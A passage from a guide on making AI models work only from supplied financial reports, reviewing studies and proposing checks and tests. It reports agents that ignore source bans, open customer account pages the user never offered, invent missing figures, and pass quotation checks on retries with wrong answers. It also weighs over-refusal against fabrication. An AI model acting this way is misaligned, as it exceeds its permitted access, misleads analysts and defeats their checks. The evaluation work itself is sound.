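| Grok Deep Search | 0.00% | 20.73% |

Under the same ban, the share of statements citing the forbidden article ranged from zero to a third, so an analyst can't assume that an instruction obeyed by one product will work in another. These rates are minimums, because an agent could read the article and then cite another page or nothing at all. Doubao and Grok, which both scored zero, didn't cite the article but may still have read it.

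The last column shows that the three systems that cited the forbidden article most also covered the most of its facts in their remaining statements. They may be better at searching. They may also have used what they read in the article in sentences that cited other sources. If so, deleting the statements that cite the article would not remove its influence.

These rates probably don't carry over directly to financial work. The agents had to search the web while avoiding Wikipedia, whose articles are often among the first results for their subjects. A model told to use only the attached report can comply by never searching, which should be easier. But the agents could write their articles from other sources, while a model with an incomplete report may have no permitted source for a missing figure.

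Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in *GapLeak*, using agents that fill in web forms for a user. They were concerned with privacy, but the task resembles working from an incomplete report. For instance, an agent handling a product return received a summary document that lacked one item the form required. The agent could also access the customer's order history, billing records and other account pages, although the user had not offered them for the task.

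The study ran six models ten times in each condition and measured the average share of these other sources that an agent opened. In the product-return task, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 2% of them when the summary was complete and 12% when it had a gap. GPT-5.4 Mini opened 22% and 46%. In a medical form task, GPT-5.4's share rose from 16.7% to 58.3%.

Agents sometimes opened other sources even when the document they were given was complete. In the product-return task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 opened between 74% and 100% of the account pages whether or not anything was missing. In a travel-booking task, several models opened more sources when the summary was complete than when it was incomplete. The form in these tests encouraged agents to add optional details, and Cheong and colleagues think this encouragement had more effect when agents had no missing item to deal with.

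In a job-application task, agents hardly ever opened the other sources, but three of the six models invented the missing email address in every run. Cheong and colleagues suggest that models invent email addresses more readily because the format is predictable, while an order number is harder to guess, but they didn't test this explanation.

A missing revenue figure may be more like the email address, because a model can guess a plausible value from the other numbers in a report. If so, banning web search could lead a model to invent a figure it would otherwise have looked up. Instructions that ban searching therefore also need to let the model leave the figure out.

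Cheong and colleagues also tried two instructions. In the milder one, they described the permitted documents as normally sufficient. In the stricter one, they told agents "do not rely on any other candidate files" (in the job-application version) and to leave unavailable fields blank. Agents still opened other sources under both instructions. In the medical task, they did so fairly often even under the strict instruction, but no longer copied what they found into the form. In the product-return task, the strict instruction reduced visits to other sources, mainly to pages that weren't needed for the required fields.

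An answer without outside figures doesn't prove that the model used only the supplied report. The model could read a news story about a company's lenders and give a gloomier view of the company's debt because of it, without mentioning the story. A log of searches and opened pages would show that the model had opened the story, so an analyst who relies on an instruction to stay within the report should use a product that keeps such a log.

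The strict instruction may have been weaker than a ban in an analyst's prompt. Cheong and colleagues put it in a separate file among the task materials and told the agent in the prompt to start there, whereas an analyst would normally put the ban in the prompt. The model was also under pressure to fill in optional details on the study's form, and a financial report doesn't create that pressure.

### Assistants that work from uploaded files

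Some products work mainly from the user's own files and cite the passages they use. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) compared one of these, Google's NotebookLM, with ChatGPT and Gemini in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the US attempt to ban TikTok. They then uploaded 10, 100 or 300 of these documents to each product (ChatGPT accepted no more than 100) and asked five questions, from very broad to very specific.

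Two of NotebookLM's 15 answers (13%) contained at least one hallucination, compared with 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini. Hagar and colleagues give conflicting counts of the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, but 10 of the 25 answers from the two combined contained hallucinations. With so few answers, the difference from NotebookLM could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.15).

Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear. The products used different models, and Gemini read all the documents at once while the other two retrieved passages. The questions didn't forbid outside evidence, and the paper doesn't state whether web search was on. The unsupported material could have come from the web, from memory or from an overconfident reading of the documents.

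The models' errors included adding claims about a document's purpose or audience and turning one person's opinion into a fact. Most errors did not involve invented names or numbers. ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, although the document it cited did not contain that idea. In financial commentary, the equivalent would be changing "management expects margins to recover" to "margins will recover". A source restriction that covers only figures would not prohibit this change.

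A product that doesn't search the web may still search the uploaded files, and that search can also fail. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having retrieval programs pick five passages from a collection of 15,311, instead of giving the model the correct passages.

| Type of question | Qwen3-235B with the right passages | Qwen3-235B with the best retrieval method |
|---|---|---|
| One passage from one filing | 39.9% | 23.8% |
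| Comparison between companies | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| One company over several years | 19.7% | 5.6% |

The right-hand column comes from samples of 500 questions, and for the last two types Jiang and colleagues sampled only questions that needed five passages or fewer. The comparison is therefore inexact, but the losses are much larger than those from adding web search to GPT-4.1. The retrieved passages left out at least one company for 57.6% of the questions involving several companies.

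Retrieval programs also fetched passages from the wrong year. On questions about several years, a program that matched exact words found passages from the right year 94.3% of the time. One that matched by meaning did so 74.7% of the time, probably because a company describes its business in much the same way every year.

This complicates the advice to supply earlier reports so that the model doesn't recall last year's figures from memory. Each extra report makes the retrieval program more likely to pick the wrong year. If the reports are short enough, an analyst can avoid retrieval by putting their full text in the prompt. Otherwise, it helps to state the exact period in the question using the report's wording, such as "three months ended 30 September 2026".

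### Switching search off or limiting it to named sites

For ratios from a complete report, the simplest choice is to switch search off, so that the model can't search the web whatever its instructions. *Fin-RATE* gives no sign that this lowers accuracy when the model has the right passages. An agent may still be able to reach the web through a browser or a programming tool with internet access, or find an old version of the accounts on the firm's shared drive. The analyst has to block each of these routes separately.

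Pages that the model has already fetched stay in the prompt after the analyst switches search off, so the analyst should start a new conversation that contains only the report and the instruction.

A *domain filter* is a setting that limits a search tool to listed websites or excludes listed ones. Excluding sites gives weak protection against wrong financial figures because so many sites republish them. If an analyst blocks one data provider, the same wrong revenue figure may come from another that copied it. A list of permitted sites is stricter: an analyst could allow only the company's investor pages and the regulator's filings database, which would exclude news stories, forums and commercial data sites.

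Such a filter limits whose figures the model can use, but not which of those figures it chooses. A company's website usually holds several years of reports, including later ones that restate earlier results. All four returns on equity in the restatement example could come from the company's own site, so the analyst still needs to specify the period and whether to use figures as first reported or as restated.

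Where the filter operates also matters. If the software discards results from other sites before the model sees them, the model can't use those results, whether or not it follows instructions. If the product only adds "use only these sites" to the prompt, the filter is just another instruction, and Wang and colleagues found that agents follow such instructions unevenly. The experiments described here tested instructions rather than software filters, so the case for a filter rests on how it works, not on a measured success rate. An analyst can ask the supplier where the filter operates and check the search log for pages from sites that should be blocked.

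### Separate passes for supplied and outside evidence

An analyst who wants both a faithful answer and some outside evidence can get them in two passes.

1. With search off, the model calculates what it can from the report and lists the missing items. The analyst saves this answer.
2. In a new conversation with search on, the model looks for the missing items only. The request names the company, the period and the definition of each figure, and asks for the source and its publication date.
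3. The analyst, or a simple program, puts the two sets of results side by side. A figure from the second pass never overwrites one from the first.

The prompt contains no web text during the first pass, so a figure from the web can't displace a supplied one. The model can still use its memory, so the earlier precautions against that apply here too. For the invented company's original report, the combined result might look like this.

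| Ratio | From the report | With outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | 8% (12 / 150) | No search needed |
| Net margin | 5% (12 / 240), using the segment total | 5.3% (12 / 225), using revenue from the company's press release |
| Interest cover | Not computed: no operating profit or interest expense | 7 times (17.5 / 2.5), both from the company's results presentation |

The two net margins differ because the press release excludes 15 million of internal sales. A single pass with search on might have given 5.3% without mentioning the segment total, or 5% without mentioning the press release. Here the reader sees both figures and can find out why they differ.

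The second pass can also reveal mistakes in the report itself, such as the misprinted net profit of 12 million in the earlier example. An analyst who adds net profit to the list of items to look up would find 21 million in the press release and could correct the report.

Two passes take longer than one, and someone has to deal with the conflicts. With 400 loan files, that could mean hundreds of small differences in rounding or definition. A firm can set a tolerance, such as 1%, and have the program record smaller differences without requiring a decision. For a share price or an exchange rate, the first pass adds little because the analyst already knows that the report won't contain it.

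### A source label on every figure

Whichever setting the analyst chooses, each figure should be labelled with its source. "Company accounts" is too vague, because it would fit every input in the restatement example. The errors that Hu and colleagues found suggest what the label should include.

| Part of the label | Example | Error it helps to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Supplied report, or web | An outside figure in place of a supplied one |
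| Document and place | Third-quarter report, segment note, page 14 | A figure that nobody can find |
| Period | Three months to 30 September 2026 | Last year's figure, or a full-year figure |
| Version | As first reported, or restated | A ratio that mixes two versions of the accounts |
| Unit and currency | Millions of dollars | Thousands read as millions |
| Publication date, for web pages | 4 November 2026 | An outdated page |

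A calculated figure needs its formula and a label for each input. "Net margin 5%, from the report" doesn't show that net profit was divided by the total of segment revenues, while "12 / 240, net profit and total of segment revenues, both from the report" does.

Each figure should be labelled with its period, even when all the figures come from one company. In one of *Fin-RATE*'s examples, a model found the correct percentages for a company's revenue by region, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years, which turned a fall into a rise. A single label for the whole answer would have identified the source correctly but would not have helped a reader find the mistake.

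Models often give a correct answer without complete evidence for it. *FinFIRST* (2026) tested 15 model configurations on 123 financial search tasks and graded both the answers and the evidence. Of the attempts that reached the correct answer, 17.48% lacked a complete, verifiable chain of evidence. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 87.59% when graders marked each requirement of a task separately, but passed only 69.11% of tasks under the strictest standard. When the evidence is incomplete, an analyst who needs to defend a correct figure to a credit committee has to find its source again by hand.

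A label can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked whether cited pages supported the statements attached to them. Excluding one system that cited very little, the share of supported statements ranged from 28.27% for Perplexity to 67.60% for LangChain with GPT-5. These figures probably understate the quality of the citations, because some pages were behind paywalls and some citations were in the wrong place. Contradictions between a statement and its source were much rarer, at 3% to 7%. An analyst who opens a cited page is therefore more likely to fail to find the figure than to find a different one.

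The origin part of the label is more reliable if software adds it. A program that runs the two passes can mark everything from the second as outside evidence without relying on the model. Its labels for the first pass are less reliable because the model may present a remembered figure as a supplied one, so someone still has to compare those figures with the report. A figure with no label should stay out of any calculation until someone has found its source.

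## Checking an answer against the supplied data

A source label shows where a figure should be, but someone still has to check that it is there. An analyst can fully check a short answer by hand in five steps.

1. Split the answer into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own. "Profit rose 20% to 12 million" is two claims.
2. Mark each figure as copied from the supplied data, computed from it, or assumed.
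3. Find each copied figure in the source, and check its unit, its period and its entity (the company, segment or fund it describes) as well as its digits.
4. Recompute the computed figures in code, using inputs that have passed step 3.
5. List the assumptions, including any that the answer doesn't state.

Some of the claims in step 1 contain no digits. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) sorts unsupported quantities by how hard they are to detect. A program that looks for currency patterns can find "USD 1.3 billion". To check "growth of 11%", it also has to compare the figure with the source. "Maintained stable debt levels" contains no number, so a checker has to understand the phrase to notice that it needs evidence.

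Suppose the invented company's report contains these figures, in millions of dollars.

| | Three months to 30 September 2026 | Three months to 30 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit | 12 | 10 |
| Retail segment revenue | 145 | 138 |
| Wholesale segment revenue | 95 | 92 |
| Cash at the end of the period | 45 | 30 |

Equity is 150 million, and a note that uses thousands of dollars gives dividends paid as 900. A model writes this summary:

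> Net profit was 12 million, up 17% on a year earlier. Retail revenue was 95 million. Cash was 30 million, and the company paid dividends of 900 million. Return on equity is 32% a year, and interest cover is 6 times.

| Claim | Marked as | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit of 12 million | Copied | Correct |
| Up 17% | Computed | Wrong arithmetic: 12 / 10 − 1 is 20%, and the model divided the increase by 12 |
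| Retail revenue of 95 million | Copied | Wrong entity: this is wholesale revenue |
| Cash of 30 million | Copied | Wrong period: this is the 2025 figure |
| Dividends of 900 million | Copied | Wrong unit: the note is in thousands |
| Return on equity of 32% a year | Computed | Correct arithmetic (4 × 12 / 150), but an unstated assumption that every quarter matches this one |
| Interest cover of 6 times | Assumed | Fabrication: the report contains neither input |

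A reader would probably notice a dividend 75 times the size of the profit. The other errors look ordinary, and a search for 95, 30 and 900 would find all of these digits in the report.

Step 4 depends on step 3 because code will use a wrong input without detecting the error. If the model had also reported cash as 20% of equity, the code would calculate 30 / 150 = 20%, which matches the model's answer, although the right answer is 45 / 150 = 30%.

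### Requiring a quotation

Software can do part of step 3 if the model has to give a page number and a quotation with each figure. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested this with ten small open-weight models and 1,000 questions about the filings of 45 American companies. A program accepted an answer if the answer cited one of the pages provided, quoted that page word for word, and gave a value that appears in the quotation.

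The best model answered 82.7% of the answerable questions correctly with valid evidence, and the worst 17.1%. Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers to answerable questions passed every check. Of these, 57% had the wrong unit or scale, 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were for the wrong item. In one case, the correct answer was 3,145, a Bank of America figure for the first nine months of 2025. The model quoted the correct line, which has four numbers, but picked −2,874.

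The program also accepted a figure in 73 of the models' 1,250 answers to questions that had no answer in the pages.

When the program named the failed check and asked the model again, accuracy rose by up to 3.9 points. But the number of wrong answers that passed never fell, and it rose significantly for four models. For Phi-4, 16 of 177 retried answers became wrong answers that passed. A model can pass the check by quoting a line that happens to contain its wrong number, so an analyst should trust a quotation from a retry less than one from the first try.

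Reasoning before answering worked better. For all five ranked models with a reasoning mode, it reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. With gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 112 to 56 per 1,000. However, the models wrote 8 to 67 times as much text.

Nandula suggests also requiring the model to quote the column header and the statement of units. In the invented summary, these quotations would expose the errors in cash and dividends. To catch the retail error, a checker must compare the summary with the row label, since the quoted line would begin with "Wholesale". Larger models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the quotation check would be no better at catching the ones they make.

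### Matching and recomputing each claim

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a checker that follows most of the procedure. It splits an answer into claims and sorts them into six types. For a numerical claim, it extracts the value, unit, period and entity and looks for a matching table cell. For a calculation, it picks a formula from a library of 47, fetches the inputs from the tables and recomputes the result, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding. It then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

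Researchers usually describe such a checker by its *recall*, the share of wrong claims that it flags, and its *precision*, the share of flagged claims that are actually wrong. A combined measure, *F1*, is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FinGround had a recall of 90.2% and a precision of 92.7%, for an F1 of 91.4%, on answers that two older OpenAI models gave to 1,200 questions. Five general-purpose checkers had F1 scores between 72.8% and 79.1%. Much of FinGround's advantage came from recomputing ratios and margins, which a checker that only compares wording can't do even when it has the right passage.

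FinGround was much weaker when the wrong value was within 5% of the true one, with recall falling to 71.4%. The fabricated revenue of 250 million in the report's first example is within 5% of the segment total of 240 million.

About half of its false alarms involved hedged wording such as "approximately", and 31% involved restated figures. A checker like this will therefore tend to flag labelled estimates, even if the analyst asked for them.

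In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts found 27 errors that FinGround had missed. About 15 were in calculations whose inputs FinGround's search step had not retrieved. The analysts could report only the errors they noticed, so FinGround may have missed more.

FinGround can also rewrite the claims it rejects, but about 4% of the rewrites introduced a new error. It has a mode that removes rejected claims without replacing them, which suits regulatory work better.

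Some invented figures are easier to spot across many answers than within one. Li and Liu trained a small model on financial text and found that it inserted the same figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", into summaries of unrelated documents. Some of these figures appeared in more than a third of its summaries. A firm with 400 loan files can search the finished answers for amounts that recur.

### Asking a second model

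A simpler check is to give another model the document, the question and the answer, and ask whether the document supports the answer. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for testing models on this task, built from filings with the American securities regulator. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how it was made. Ji, Seyler and colleagues took passages of about 500 tokens from four types of filing and had Llama-3.3-70B write a faithful and a hallucinated answer to a question about each. Human experts checked a subset. The team then added real filing text to each passage, up to 30,000 tokens in all, so that the passage fell at the beginning, middle or end.

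Detection got worse as the documents grew longer. The effect of where the relevant passage appears is less certain. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answering questions used the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle, but a later replication did not always find this. The finding may also not apply to detectors, which already have an answer to compare with the text. If a source label names a page, the analyst can shorten the text by giving the detector only that page and the ones next to it.

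A high score on PHANTOM doesn't prove that a detector checks answers against the source document. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer is shorter than 28 words, while at least half of the faithful ones have 25 or fewer. Flagging every answer of 28 words or more would therefore be right at least 75% of the time without using the document.

To find out which errors a detector misses, Chen and colleagues had a model write hallucinated answers in nine categories and confirmed 3,654 of them in a separate pass. The table shows how often a detector based on a language model accepted these answers as faithful.

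| Kind of error | Missed |
|---|---|
| Invented or altered regulation | 5.3% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong name of a company, person or other entity | 17.6% |
| Faulty reasoning (two categories) | 23.6% and 38.2% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Departure from the question's instructions | 28.5% |
| PHANTOM's own style of hallucination | 46.8% |

The figure for dates is doubtful, because another table in the paper implies that the detector missed none. Overall, the detector was good at finding a changed number in an otherwise correct sentence and much worse at finding a bad inference. It also missed more of the answers that departed further from the correct one. An analyst who uses such a detector should spend more time checking the commentary than the figures.

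The low miss rate for planted wrong numbers may not carry over to the errors in Nandula's test. A planted number often appears nowhere in the source, but a figure taken from the wrong column does appear there, on the right line.

Chen and colleagues then rewrote the prompt so that the detector first decides whether an answer is hallucinated and then names the type. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6%. But the new prompt included the correct answer, and an analyst who already had the correct answer would not need a detector. In addition, about 89% of the test answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have been more accurate than the original detector. If the original detector was also given the correct answer, that may explain why its miss rate stayed between 19% and 24% regardless of document length.

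### When the checker gets bad evidence

Kumar and colleagues tested detectors on 755 answers about annual filings, 513 of which were supported by the evidence. They gave each detector the filing page, first alone and then with a list of facts that a program had extracted from it. They did not correct the list by hand, so it contained the program's mistakes, but they planted no errors in it.

Given only the page, model judges and methods that compare meanings scored an F1 of 0.82 to 0.86 at recognising supported answers. These scores are only slightly higher than the F1 of 0.81 from calling all 755 answers supported, which would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 68%.

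The *Matthews correlation* doesn't reward that strategy. It is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and TN count the answers correctly called supported and unsupported, FP counts unsupported answers called supported, and FN counts supported answers called unsupported. A perfect detector scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

| Detector | F1, page alone | Matthews correlation, page alone | Matthews correlation, with extracted facts | Fall |
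|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.863 | 0.505 | 0.205 | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.849 | 0.493 | 0.159 | 68% |
| Vectara's trained classifier | 0.848 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 44% |
| LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported words | 0.827 | 0.343 | 0.054 | 84% |
| Similarity of meaning (Qwen) | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 | 9% |

The extracted facts improved the Qwen judge's verdict on 20 answers and worsened it on 93. The most common problem was a fact attached to the wrong period. Kumar and colleagues concluded that model judges relied on the list of facts more than the prose, even when the two disagreed. Comparing meanings was more robust but had been less accurate to begin with.

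These scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose each detector's best cut-off on the same 755 answers. Only one person labelled each answer, and the labelling rules rejected an answer if the extracted fact behind it was wrong, so a few "unsupported" answers may match the page. The scores still fell enough to justify giving a checker the original report instead of a table that another program extracted from it.

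### Signals from inside the model

A firm that runs its own model can also check the model's internal calculations for signs that an answer is wrong. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tried this with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on FinQA, a set of calculation questions about company filings. Each model answered each question once and then eight more times, and Wang called the first answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, so agreement between repeated answers is not enough to show that a figure is correct.

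While a model writes, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Wang took the lists from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, averaged them across the answer's tokens, and trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from this average whether the answer was correct.

Wang measured success by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. On confident answers, the probes scored 0.70 to 0.77, while the best signal from the models' output, such as word probabilities or the model's assessment of its own answer, scored 0.55 to 0.62. In a smaller trial over all answers, a probe on a copy of one model with random weights reached 0.63 from surface features of the text, so part of the probes' score may not depend on what the model learned in training.

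A probe is most useful for deciding which answers to review first. If reviewers can read 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, they find 45% of the errors by following the probe's ranking, 37% by following the model's own verdict, and 20% by choosing at random. Even with the probe, more than half of the errors remain in the answers nobody reads.

The probes' advantage was largest for wrong calculations and wrong signs. They had no consistent advantage for scale errors. Wang also accepted most answers that were off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, because FinQA's answer key often uses decimals where models write percentages. The study therefore provides little evidence about the unit errors that were so common in Nandula's test.

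A probe's AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when it was trained on one set of questions and tested on another, so a firm would have to train a separate probe for each task. Analysts who use a commercial service can't use a probe because they can't access the model's internal numbers.

### Real figures that answer another question

An answer can agree with the data and still be the wrong answer to the question. Yadav and colleagues tested whether a judge model would detect such answers, using 162 answers models had given from vaguely named fund records. In 44 of them, the model had put the user's label on a figure that measured something else. Another 52 were *silent readings*, in which the model answered correctly under one interpretation of the question without stating that interpretation, such as giving the return on a single investment to someone who invests every month. The researchers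 classed 61 answers as acceptable and the remaining five as confused about dates.

GPT-6.1 Sol judged all 162 with different amounts of information. The data dictionary in the table neutrally describes what each field measures, without reference to the question. For example, it would define "growth" as the month's change in fund assets.

| Judge knew the intended reading | Judge also had | Mislabelled figures named (of 44) | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
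|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing else | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

The data alone helped little and may have made the judge more lenient. When the judge had the intended reading, it passed 18 wrong answers without the figures in the record and 43 with them, although the change was not consistent across questions. A cruder check, a program that only confirmed that each percentage appeared in the data, did no better, passing 31 of 35 misleading answers in trial runs.

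With the dictionary, the judge named 40 mislabelled figures, up from 23, even when it didn't know the intended reading. The 42 wrong answers it still passed were all silent readings, which interpret a vague question without saying how. The judge had to decide whether each answer addressed the question as asked, and these answers did. A rule requiring every answer to state its interpretation might catch them, but Yadav and colleagues did not test one.

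An analyst checking an answer to their own question can tell the judge which entity, period and basis they meant, which a firm deploying an assistant can't know for every customer. Given that information and the dictionary, the judge passed no wrong answers but rejected 23 of the 61 acceptable ones. With that many false rejections, the judge is better suited to choosing answers for a person to read than to blocking them automatically.

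The experiment covered only two judges and one country's mutual funds. The dictionary also helped the smaller judge, gpt-oss-20b. When it was not given the intended reading, it caught 24 mislabelled figures with the dictionary, up from 7 without it.

### What attribution adds

Attribution links each part of an answer to whatever supports it. A page number is enough for a copied figure, but a ratio also needs its formula. For *FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote answers to 1,008 questions that compare two companies' quarterly reports. For each clause, they recorded the supporting paragraphs, any financial concept it relied on and, if it contained a calculation, a short Python program. A reader can do much of step 4 by running the program and checking which inputs it uses.

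The models tested are old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o wrote code that ran 9% of the time when it added the code after finishing the answer, and 26% when it wrote both together. Current models write far better code, but the order probably still matters, because a model that writes the code afterward has to justify a number it has already given. An analyst should ask for the formula along with the figure.

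Asking a model to review and revise its own answer did not generally improve it. Only the share of code that ran went up, probably because running the code gave the model error messages it could not have produced by rereading. In a sample of 150 GPT-4o answers, 25% of the errors involved wrong, redundant or missing evidence, and 20% were mistakes in extracting or calculating numbers. Another 15% came from outside knowledge the model used without citing.

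A citation can also point to the wrong place even when the number is right. *FinRank* (Mansouri, Saad and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,185 questions about 22 companies' filings to test whether search programs find the right evidence. Similar statements recur in different sections of a filing, in different periods and in the filings of similar companies. For instance, the invented company's equity of 150 million might also appear in a loan agreement as the minimum it must maintain. Citing the loan agreement would give the correct number this quarter but probably not next quarter.

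Mansouri and colleagues report that one of the larger search models, with 7 billion parameters, scored only 44.8% on a measure of how much of the right evidence appears in the first ten results. When programs had to choose between a right and a wrong passage, their accuracy was 13.0 to 20.5 points lower if the wrong passage was deliberately similar to the right one than if it was random. An automatic checker that begins by searching for evidence can also pick the wrong passage and use it to confirm a figure.

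### What a person still has to check

Code can confirm that 12 / 150 is 8%, but someone has to decide whether that is the right formula. Many analysts divide profit by the average of opening and closing equity instead. If the invented company began the quarter with equity of 130 million, the average is 140 million and the return is 8.6%. Both results can be calculated from the report, so a checker can't determine which is right without the firm's own definition.

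The list of assumptions needs similar judgement. Multiplying a quarter's profit by four might be reasonable for a water company but badly wrong for a toy retailer that earns most of its profit before Christmas. A checker can confirm that the answer states the assumption, but the analyst has to know the business to judge whether it is sensible.

A person should also read the commentary for changes of meaning, such as a manager's hope restated as a forecast, because the detector in Chen and colleagues' test missed unsupported inferences far more often than wrong numbers. Reading some answers that passed every automatic check also helps, since a reviewer who sees only flagged answers won't find the errors the checker misses.

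Omissions are the hardest errors to find by checking an answer's claims, because a summary can leave out a note about a breached loan condition even when every claim it makes is correct. For a credit decision, the reviewer should read the report's main tables and notes before reading the model's answer.

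## Testing the arrangement before relying on it

An analyst can build a test from the firm's own documents, using questions whose right answers are already known. Unlike checking answers one at a time, the test can show how often a given combination of model, instruction and search setting fails, and whether a different instruction would do better.

### Building matched questions

The simplest test is to ask the model the same question about two versions of a report that are identical except that the relevant figure has been removed from one. The model should give the figure when it is present and usually abstain and name the missing item when it is not. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of personal assistants, uses this design, with 100 answerable questions and 100 counterparts that keep the topic and answer format but lack the evidence. If the unanswerable questions looked different, a model could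 pass by recognising the type of question without checking the evidence.

Removing a figure takes more than deleting one cell. A company's interest expense, for example, may also appear in the cash flow statement, in a note on debt or, rounded, in the chairman's letter, and a reader may be able to derive it from operating profit and profit before tax. The analyst has to search for every form of the figure and try to derive it, because otherwise the test will count a correct answer as a fabrication. *MARO* (2026), a set of questions about Korean policy reports, gives a reason for each unanswerable question and describes the search that confirmed the gap. If a legitimate substitute remains, such as the segment total for revenue, the answer key should accept it when the model discloses the substitution.

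Some answerable questions should also come from incomplete reports. If every complete report has an answer and every incomplete one doesn't, a model can score perfectly by refusing whenever it notices a gap. Asking for both return on equity and interest cover from the same incomplete report prevents this. For a similar reason, *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) included mild edits after which a competent model should still answer. It also started from questions that the leading models had answered correctly, so that a later failure was probably due to the edit.

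Software can produce many test questions quickly. *FAITH* (2025) builds its questions automatically from the annual reports of large American companies, where the true values are available. But someone still has to review the questions. In four successive reviews of Nandula's questions about company filings, 87, 76, 96 and 98 out of 100 passed, and each of the first three reviews led to changes in the wording. An AI assistant did the reviewing, so some faults may remain.

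### Finding out where a wrong figure came from

JurisTech's AirAsia test left it unclear whether models had guessed the missing figures or remembered them. An analyst can design a test that distinguishes guessing from remembering by choosing the documents carefully and recording the true values.

| Document | What the answer contains | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Private file, figure removed | Any number for the missing figure | A guess |
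| Public report, figure removed | The published value | Memory or web search |
| Public report, figure removed | Some other number | A guess, or a figure for another period or version |
| Public report, figure altered | The original value | Memory or web search |

Private loan files are best for measuring how often a model guesses, because neither its training data nor the web should contain them. Altered public reports are better for measuring how often it uses figures from memory or search instead of the supplied data. Masking the company's name is a weaker safeguard, since a model may still recognise the business.

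The analyst then runs the same items under each instruction, with search on and off. Two instructions and two search settings give four runs, or 800 answers for 200 items. If the original value appears only when search is on, it probably came from the web. Adding a run with no source restriction would show what effect the restriction has, which most of the experiments described earlier could not show.

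Each item needs a new conversation, because a model that has just read the complete report could carry the figure over to the incomplete one. The task should also resemble the real work. Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) found in *Expect the Unexpected* that models fabricated more when asked to write a text, such as a blog post, than when asked a question. An analyst who wants a model to write commentary should therefore test it on that task.

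### Three rates instead of one score

The results need at least three measures:

- *Fabrication rate* = fabrications / missing-data items
- *False-refusal rate* = false refusals / answerable items
- *Accuracy on answerable items* = correct answers / answerable items

The last two don't add up to 100%, because a model can also answer an answerable question wrongly. The analyst should count disclosed substitutions and labelled estimates separately, and decide before the test whether they are acceptable.

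A model that reliably refuses unanswerable questions can still do badly on answerable ones. In Nandula's test, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 correctly abstained on all 125 questions whose figure was absent, but gave correct answers with valid evidence to only 42.3% of the answerable ones. In one of Muhamed and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it should have answered.

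Kamble and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a test using American annual reports. OpenAI's o3-mini coped best with misspelt questions, incomplete questions and scanning errors, giving acceptable answers throughout in 90% of cases, but it fabricated information in 41% of cases when the document was missing or irrelevant. Palmyra-Fin, the best model at declining to answer, was made by Writer, which also built the benchmark. All these models are old, but a newer model can have the same trade-off between handling flawed input and declining when it lacks the right document.

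Here is an invented test of two instructions on 100 missing-data items and 100 answerable ones. Instruction B is the more cautious.

| | Instruction A | Instruction B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data: fabrications | 30 | 12 |
| Missing data: acceptable responses | 70 | 88 |
| Answerable: correct answers | 91 | 80 |
| Answerable: wrong answers | 5 | 5 |
| Answerable: false refusals | 4 | 15 |

B has the higher combined score, handling 168 of the 200 items properly (84%) compared with 161 for A (80.5%). But the combined score reflects real use only if half of the analyst's questions lack data. If only 5% do, the expected scores are 90% for A and 80% for B.

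### When extra caution is worth its cost

The analyst also has to decide how bad a fabrication is compared with a false refusal. If *s* is the share of real questions that lack data, B is better when one fabrication costs more than

(1 − *s*) / *s* × (0.15 − 0.04) / (0.30 − 0.12)

false refusals. If half of the questions lack data, the threshold is about 0.6, so B is better even if a fabrication is somewhat less harmful than a false refusal. If 5% lack data, the threshold is about 12.

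If 50 of 1,000 real questions lacked data, A would produce about 15 fabrications and 38 false refusals, while B would produce about 6 fabrications and 143 false refusals. B would therefore prevent about 9 fabrications but add about 105 false refusals.

For a credit decision, I would still choose B. After a false refusal, someone usually has to spend a few minutes with the report, while an invented interest cover ratio could contribute to a bad loan. The choice is less clear for an internal summary, or where later checks catch most fabrications. If those checks caught two thirds of them without added time or expense, the threshold would rise from about 12 to about 35.

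An analyst can estimate *s* by reading a sample of past requests and counting those that the supplied documents could not answer. The estimate is worth making carefully, because *s* changes the threshold by a factor of 19 in this example.

### Whether the difference could be chance

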